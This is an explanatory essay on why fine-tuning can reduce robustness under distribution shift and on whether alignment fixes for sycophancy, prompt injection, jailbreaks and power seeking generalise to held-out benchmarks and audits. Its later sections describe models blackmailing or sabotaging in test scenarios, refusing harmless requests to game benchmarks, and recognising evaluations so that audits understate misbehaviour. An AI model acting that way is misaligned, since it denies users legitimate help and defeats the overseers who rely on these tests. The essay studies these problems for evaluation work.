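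Kumar and colleagues explain the damage with a linear model, $f(x) = v^\top Bx$, where the matrix $B$ computes the features and $v$ is the head. Suppose the true relationship is $y = x_1 + x_2$, the single pretrained feature is already $x_1 + x_2$, and $x_2$ is always zero in the training data. If the developer trains only the head, $v$ rises to 1 and the model is correct on all inputs, including those where $x_2$ is not zero.

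Suppose instead that the developer starts with $v = 0$ and trains everything in very small steps. Write the feature as $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, with both weights initially 1. The training data never involve $x_2$, so $b_2$ stays at 1 while $b_1$ changes. Gradient descent in this model keeps $v^2 - b_1^2$ constant at −1, and training ends when $vb_1 = 1$. Together these conditions give $b_1 \approx 1.27$ and $v \approx 0.79$, so the final model is

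$$f(x) \approx x_1 + 0.79\,x_2$$

It fits the training data perfectly but underestimates the effect of $x_2$ by 21%. Stopping early would not help, because the coefficient of $x_2$ equals $v$, which rises steadily from 0 and never exceeds 0.79. Training the head first helps because it brings $v$ to 1. The training error is then zero, so full fine-tuning changes nothing.

Early stopping was not enough in real networks either. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the OOD test data to choose the learning rate and stopping point, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% OOD accuracy, against 67.1% for training the head alone. Their feature measurements support the theory less clearly. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images only about 13% further than those of OOD images, whereas in the linear model features outside the training directions don't move at all. Training the head first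 reduced both movements by a factor of about 17 or more, as the theory predicts.

The theory also implies that freezing features helps only if they are good and the shift is large. When Kumar and colleagues used a weaker pretrained network on Living-17, full fine-tuning reached 71% OOD accuracy and training only the head reached 66%. On CIFAR-10.1, which closely resembles the training data, full fine-tuning was almost ten points better. The features also need to change for the unseen sketches in PACS, where full fine-tuning of an ImageNet model did much better than retraining only its last layer.

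These conditions may explain why Wenzel and colleagues found full fine-tuning better on most tasks when they used all the training images. They saw no trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy in their 172 scatter plots, but they left out every model with only the head trained, so the plots could not show the trade-off that Kumar and colleagues found.

### Robustness that fades during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues tested models after every pass through the fine-tuning data. The pretrained models' effective robustness rose to a peak and then declined. It disappeared almost entirely on close repeats of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests, but some remained on ObjectNet and on artistic renditions. Larger models and those with more pretraining data reached higher peaks, while models trained from scratch had no clear peak. The pattern also appeared when the researchers trained only the last layer.

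A developer should let training finish despite this decline, because ID and OOD accuracy were both still rising as effective robustness fell. Andreassen and colleagues' fitted curve for CIFAR-10 predicts 82.6% OOD accuracy for a model with 92% ID accuracy, and 91.8% for one with 97%. If a model has three points of effective robustness at 92% ID accuracy and none at 97%, its OOD accuracy still rises from 85.6% to 91.8%.

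Preventing the model from forgetting its pretraining did not preserve its effective robustness. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. When they mixed ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data, its ImageNet accuracy fell only to 63%, but its effective robustness was no higher. Accuracy on the pretraining data is therefore a poor check on whether fine-tuning has made a model less robust.

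### Averaging the original and fine-tuned models

A developer can also fine-tune freely and then undo part of the change. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) did this with CLIP, which can classify pictures without fine-tuning by matching them to descriptions of the classes. Retraining only CLIP's last layer, without undoing any of the change, raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4% but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 73.3% to 71.8%, so freezing the other layers evidently did not prevent all specialisation.

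Their method, WiSE-FT, averages the parameters of the original model, $\theta_0$, and the fine-tuned one, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

If fine-tuning changed only the last layer, averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models is the same as averaging their outputs. If it changed every layer, there is no general reason for weight averaging to work, and averaging two separately trained networks usually gives one no better than an untrained network. But the fine-tuned model started from the original's weights, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high all along the straight line between the two models' weights.

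Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 was close to the best choice in most of their experiments. The averaged model scored 6.2 points higher than the fine-tuned model on images from new iWildCam cameras and 3.5 points higher on shifted satellite images. Across these and four other shifts, in-distribution performance never fell by more than 0.3 points. The averaged model is the same size as the original, so it takes no longer to run.

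The half-way point is not always a good choice, so a developer should test several values of $\alpha$. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), which studies another fine-tuning method, reports that a medium value did not bring the usual gains, possibly because the new method had moved the parameters too far from the original model.

Wortsman and colleagues also found that small changes in fine-tuning settings could change OOD accuracy substantially, and that choosing settings by ID accuracy did not find the best ones. Higher learning rates often improved ID accuracy while greatly reducing OOD accuracy. This warning is more relevant to a developer tuning one pretrained model than the rising trend across Wenzel and colleagues' nine architectures.

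### Fine-tuning with few labels

Training only the head beat full fine-tuning on 40% of Wenzel and colleagues' tasks with ten training images per class. Full fine-tuning was therefore at least as good on most tasks, even though so few examples provide little evidence for changing a model's features. Scarce data can't explain Kumar and colleagues' results, since their training sets ranged from about 20,000 images to more than a million.

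Singh and colleagues report results more favourable to small models. They froze ImageNet-pretrained networks and trained classifiers on top, using between 1,370 and 25,931 iWildCam photographs and between 3,000 and 30,000 tissue images. On both datasets, a small ViT achieved the best OOD results, ahead of the larger version. It did not have this advantage on ImageNet itself. They conclude that no single model or size is best everywhere.

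Methods that had improved robustness with full training sets, including training the head first, often failed with these smaller sets. The exception was averaging the original and fine-tuned versions of CLIP, which helped on the camera traps and the tissue slides even with little data. But CLIP was a weaker starting point on these datasets than the ViT pretrained with DINO, so improving CLIP does not necessarily produce the best model available.

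### Which constraint to try first

Of the three proposals, limiting what fine-tuning can change has the best support for most developers. It is most likely to help when the pretrained features already suit the task and the new data differ greatly from the fine-tuning data. Using fewer parameters has support in narrower conditions, such as when labels are scarce or when a developer reweights known groups and the model can memorise the rare ones. There is little reason to prefer less pretraining in itself, although a broad pretraining set may work better than a narrow one. Wenzel and colleagues were therefore largely right about shrinking pretrained models, but not about the risk of specialisation, which can be large even when ID accuracy is rising.

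An ecologist with a good pretrained model could train the head first, fine-tune the whole network and then average the result with the head-only version. The ecologist could try eleven values of $\alpha$, the weight on the fine-tuned network, from 0 to 1 without further training, testing each mixture on photographs from held-out sites. Neighbouring mixtures will make many of the same mistakes, which limits how much choosing the best one inflates its score. If the best value is close to 0, fine-tuning the whole network has probably hurt performance at those sites, and the ecologist can keep the head-only model.

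## Held-out tests of alignment training

In alignment training, developers fine-tune language models to remove behavioural faults such as sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong), hallucination (making claims that a source does not support) and power seeking (taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage). They measure a fault with a benchmark and adjust the training until the score improves. The fault may still be just as common in conversations unlike the benchmark, much as a classifier can improve on images from familiar camera sites but not on images from new ones.

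### Choosing a held-out benchmark

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested for this with ten faults. For each fault, five AI agents, all instances of Claude Opus 4.8, spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying each one for about half an hour on a small open model, and using the scores to decide what to try next. The scores came from three to five development benchmarks, whose names the agents knew but whose test questions they never saw.

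On each benchmark $b$, the score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is low if any one share is low. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks scores about 19%, although its ordinary average is 54%.

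Chen and colleagues set two criteria for the held-out benchmark. It had to test the same mechanism as the development benchmarks, because one fault can arise in several ways. For example, a model that lies under pressure may need different training from one that lies when instructed to. The benchmark also had to come from a different distribution, so that a method could not succeed by fitting the development benchmarks' particular subjects or situations. The change could be of three kinds:

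- *Scenario.* For power seeking, the held-out test used text-adventure games from the same collection as the development games, but not the same games.
- *Domain.* For hallucination, it used a different dataset, in which the model checks whether a summary agrees with its source.
- *Format.* For prompt injection, where a model obeys an instruction hidden in the data it is processing, the held-out test made the model act as an agent with tools.

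The first criterion helps satisfy the second of the four premises for held-out images, that the held-out and target shifts depend on the same thing. But it also limits what a good result means, because a model that stops lying under pressure on both kinds of benchmark may still lie when instructed to.

### Development, held-out and audit results

The third test was Petri, an open-source tool for auditing language models. An auditor model invents a situation and converses with the model under test, and a judge model scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. Chen and colleagues took the few methods with the best development scores, chose the one that did best on the held-out benchmark, and audited it. Because they used the held-out benchmark to choose the method, it became a validation set, and the audit was the only test that played no part in the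 choice.

The next table compares the three tests. Its development figures come from another version of the report, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). The first two columns of results are for the method with the best development score, which was not always the method audited.

| Fault | Development gap closed | Held-out score | Petri score, three-turn audit |
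|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 79% | improved | 8.7 → 2.1 |
| Deception | 82% | improved | 7.5 → 5.7 |
| Eight others | 26% (sycophancy) to 96% (reward hacking) | improved for all eight | improved in almost every case |

The development scores are somewhat too high, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. The held-out scores do not have this bias, and an improvement on all ten is good evidence that the training did more than fit the development benchmarks.

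This is weaker evidence that either score can predict the audit results. Nearly every result was an improvement, so there were few failures to predict. A developer also needs to know which of several methods will do best. For two faults, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places in the development ranking, 100 times each.

| Place in the development ranking | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
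|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Selected method, near the top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The development score separated poor methods from average ones but barely separated average ones from the best. The lowest-ranked method for deception slightly improved results on every development benchmark, but in the audit it did worse than no training. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per fault are too few to tell whether the benefit levels off. The small models may also have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn.

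The development results and the audits disagreed more clearly in two other runs, where the agents could train a method only if a judge model rated it sufficiently novel. For power seeking, the best novel method and the best ordinary one each closed 41% of the development gap, but the novel one was far safer in the audits. For sycophancy, the novel method closed more of the gap (34% against 23%) but did worse in the audits, barely improving on the untrained model.

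Chen and colleagues report no similar comparison for held-out scores. Their study therefore supports using a held-out benchmark to check whether a fix generalises at all, but does not show that a held-out benchmark ranks fixes better than the development benchmarks do.

A fix may also damage something that none of these tests measures. Accuracy on an instruction-following test fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so the methods passed the capability check, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten cases. Anthropic, in its summary of the study, describes the fixes as not degrading capabilities.

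### Several benchmarks or one

Chen and colleagues also had agents develop a method against prompt injection using only one benchmark. The method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but the figures were −11.9% and 2.0% on two tests from another benchmark, Tensor Trust. They conclude that the method had learned something specific to the benchmark it was developed on. However, the other version of their paper also reports that the method closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the held-out test with tools. A developer who had held out only one of these two benchmarks would have judged the method a success or a failure depending on which one it was.

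The result was similar for jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model will comply. Three teams of agents each used a different benchmark, and the typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the respective benchmarks. But each team's winning method changed the average score on benchmarks the team had not used by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

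A model can also do well on these benchmarks by refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones. On HarmBench, one of the three, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted. Another set of harmful requests would not expose this shortcut, just as photos of cows on grass in another country would not expose a classifier that relies on grass, so the held-out data need to include harmless requests too.

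Held-out data can also be too similar to the training data if the same program writes both. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts with one example of bad behaviour, guesses what kinds of request might cause it, and generates examples of each kind. It sets aside about a tenth of these kinds, often the most unusual, for OOD testing. After training against sycophancy, a model with 7 billion parameters failed on 5.3% of the OOD examples. On a benchmark by other researchers, its rate of sycophancy fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but judged by the generated examples alone, the sycophancy would have seemed nearly gone.

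An OOD set can be easier than the validation set. In the same study, a simpler method for resisting jailbreaks failed on 19% of the validation examples but 12.7% of the OOD examples.

### Training on situations like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of specialisation. The researchers put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22% of trials. They had pretrained the model before publishing the original scenarios, so contamination could not have affected this figure.

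They then generated thousands of similar situations and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved well. This only reduced misbehaviour on the test to 15%. Training on responses that also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced it to about 3%. But training on such situations did not reduce misbehaviour in a held-out automated audit, which covered a wider range of conduct.

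In another training set, users facing ethical dilemmas ask the assistant for advice, and the assistant has no opportunity to blackmail anyone. This set had only 3 million tokens but improved the test score as much as a set of test-like situations about 28 times larger, and it gave the best overall result in the audit. Two models with nearly the same test score can therefore differ in how well they behave in other situations, and a low score is better evidence of good behavior there when the training data were unlike the test.

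Anthropic's released models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on situations like those in the test, almost never committed blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the test-like situations.

### Broader training and more distant tests

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested one intervention on many held-out evaluations. They gave two models the same amount of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. For one model, they replaced 5% of the usual data with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction.

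| Test | Result of the added conversations |
|---|---|
| Development: new conversations of the same kind | score rose from 0.406 to 0.607 |
| Held out: 53 independently built evaluations | better on 44, by an average of 9.1 points over all 53 |
| Statistically significant changes among the 53 | 30 improvements, 3 declines |

In a separate experiment, training on conversations about health alone improved results on 17 evaluations of other subjects, including tests of deception and cheating on code, so shared subject matter is unlikely to explain the gains. However, all 53 results in the table compare the same two models, so chance differences between their training runs could affect many of the results together.

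Jagadeesh and colleagues also measured whether OpenAI models that do well on one alignment evaluation do well on others. The average rank correlation between evaluations was only 0.107. If every pair had that correlation, the mean of ten evaluations would have a correlation of 0.24 with an eleventh, by the earlier formula for averaging held-out datasets. The real correlations varied widely, and the trait score had a correlation of 0.84 with a test of deception. A broad intervention can still improve most of a set of weakly correlated evaluations, but a model's rank on one held-out evaluation may be a poor guide to its rank on another.

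OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment in which the effect of training faded on tests less like the training data. The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents about AI systems behaving well, a second on documents about AI systems behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on the positive documents did best and the copy trained on the negative ones did worst. On most of the chat evaluations, those two copies did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

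Examples of bad behaviour, given to the second copy, had much the same effect in chat as examples of good behaviour, so the improvement probably didn't come from showing good behaviour. A developer who compared only the first and third copies would have concluded that it did. The result may be specific to these documents, because Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents about the principles Claude should follow and stories about well-behaved AI systems.

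### Where the comparison with images breaks down

Benchmarks for a fault resemble camera sites in many ways, and a second benchmark is likewise worth more than extra questions from the first. But there is much less evidence on prediction. Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned thousands of classifiers, while Chen and colleagues audited four methods for each of two faults. A score unrelated to the audit would still rank four methods correctly one time in 24.

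Audits are also noisier than counts of correct labels. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) compared ways of filtering fine-tuning data, with 1,500 audits for each. In conversations of up to 30 turns, the model trained on unfiltered data scored 0.13 points worse than the original model, and a model trained on data filtered by the proposed method scored 0.09 points worse. In 10-turn conversations, the unfiltered model scored 0.26 points worse and the filtered model 0.31 points worse. These differences are too small to rank the two models reliably.

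An image classifier makes mistakes often enough for them to be counted, but some of a language model's most serious faults may be rare. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that 100 audits will find nothing, and about 3,000 are needed for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. An auditor can search for situations that provoke the fault, but the rate found that way does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes audits in which some kinds of misbehaviour took far more trials to bring out than others.

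A language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result, which an animal classifier cannot do. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the test situations, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 5%. If training raises the share it recognises to 90%, the measured rate falls to 1%, although its behaviour in real situations has not changed. A held-out benchmark would show the same false improvement if the model recognised its test situations equally often.

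In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning on sycophantic data made three of four models significantly more likely to recognise evaluations, but their measured misalignment hardly changed.

In later runs on larger models, the agents optimised the Petri score directly, so the audit was no longer held out. Chen and colleagues rejected any method in these runs that made a model show more signs of recognising the audit. The judge could score only signs that appeared in the conversation, so a model that recognised the audit without revealing it would have passed. Tests based on real use should be harder to recognise. In one evaluation, OpenAI removes identifying details from ChatGPT conversations and has the model write the next reply, which another model checks for deception.
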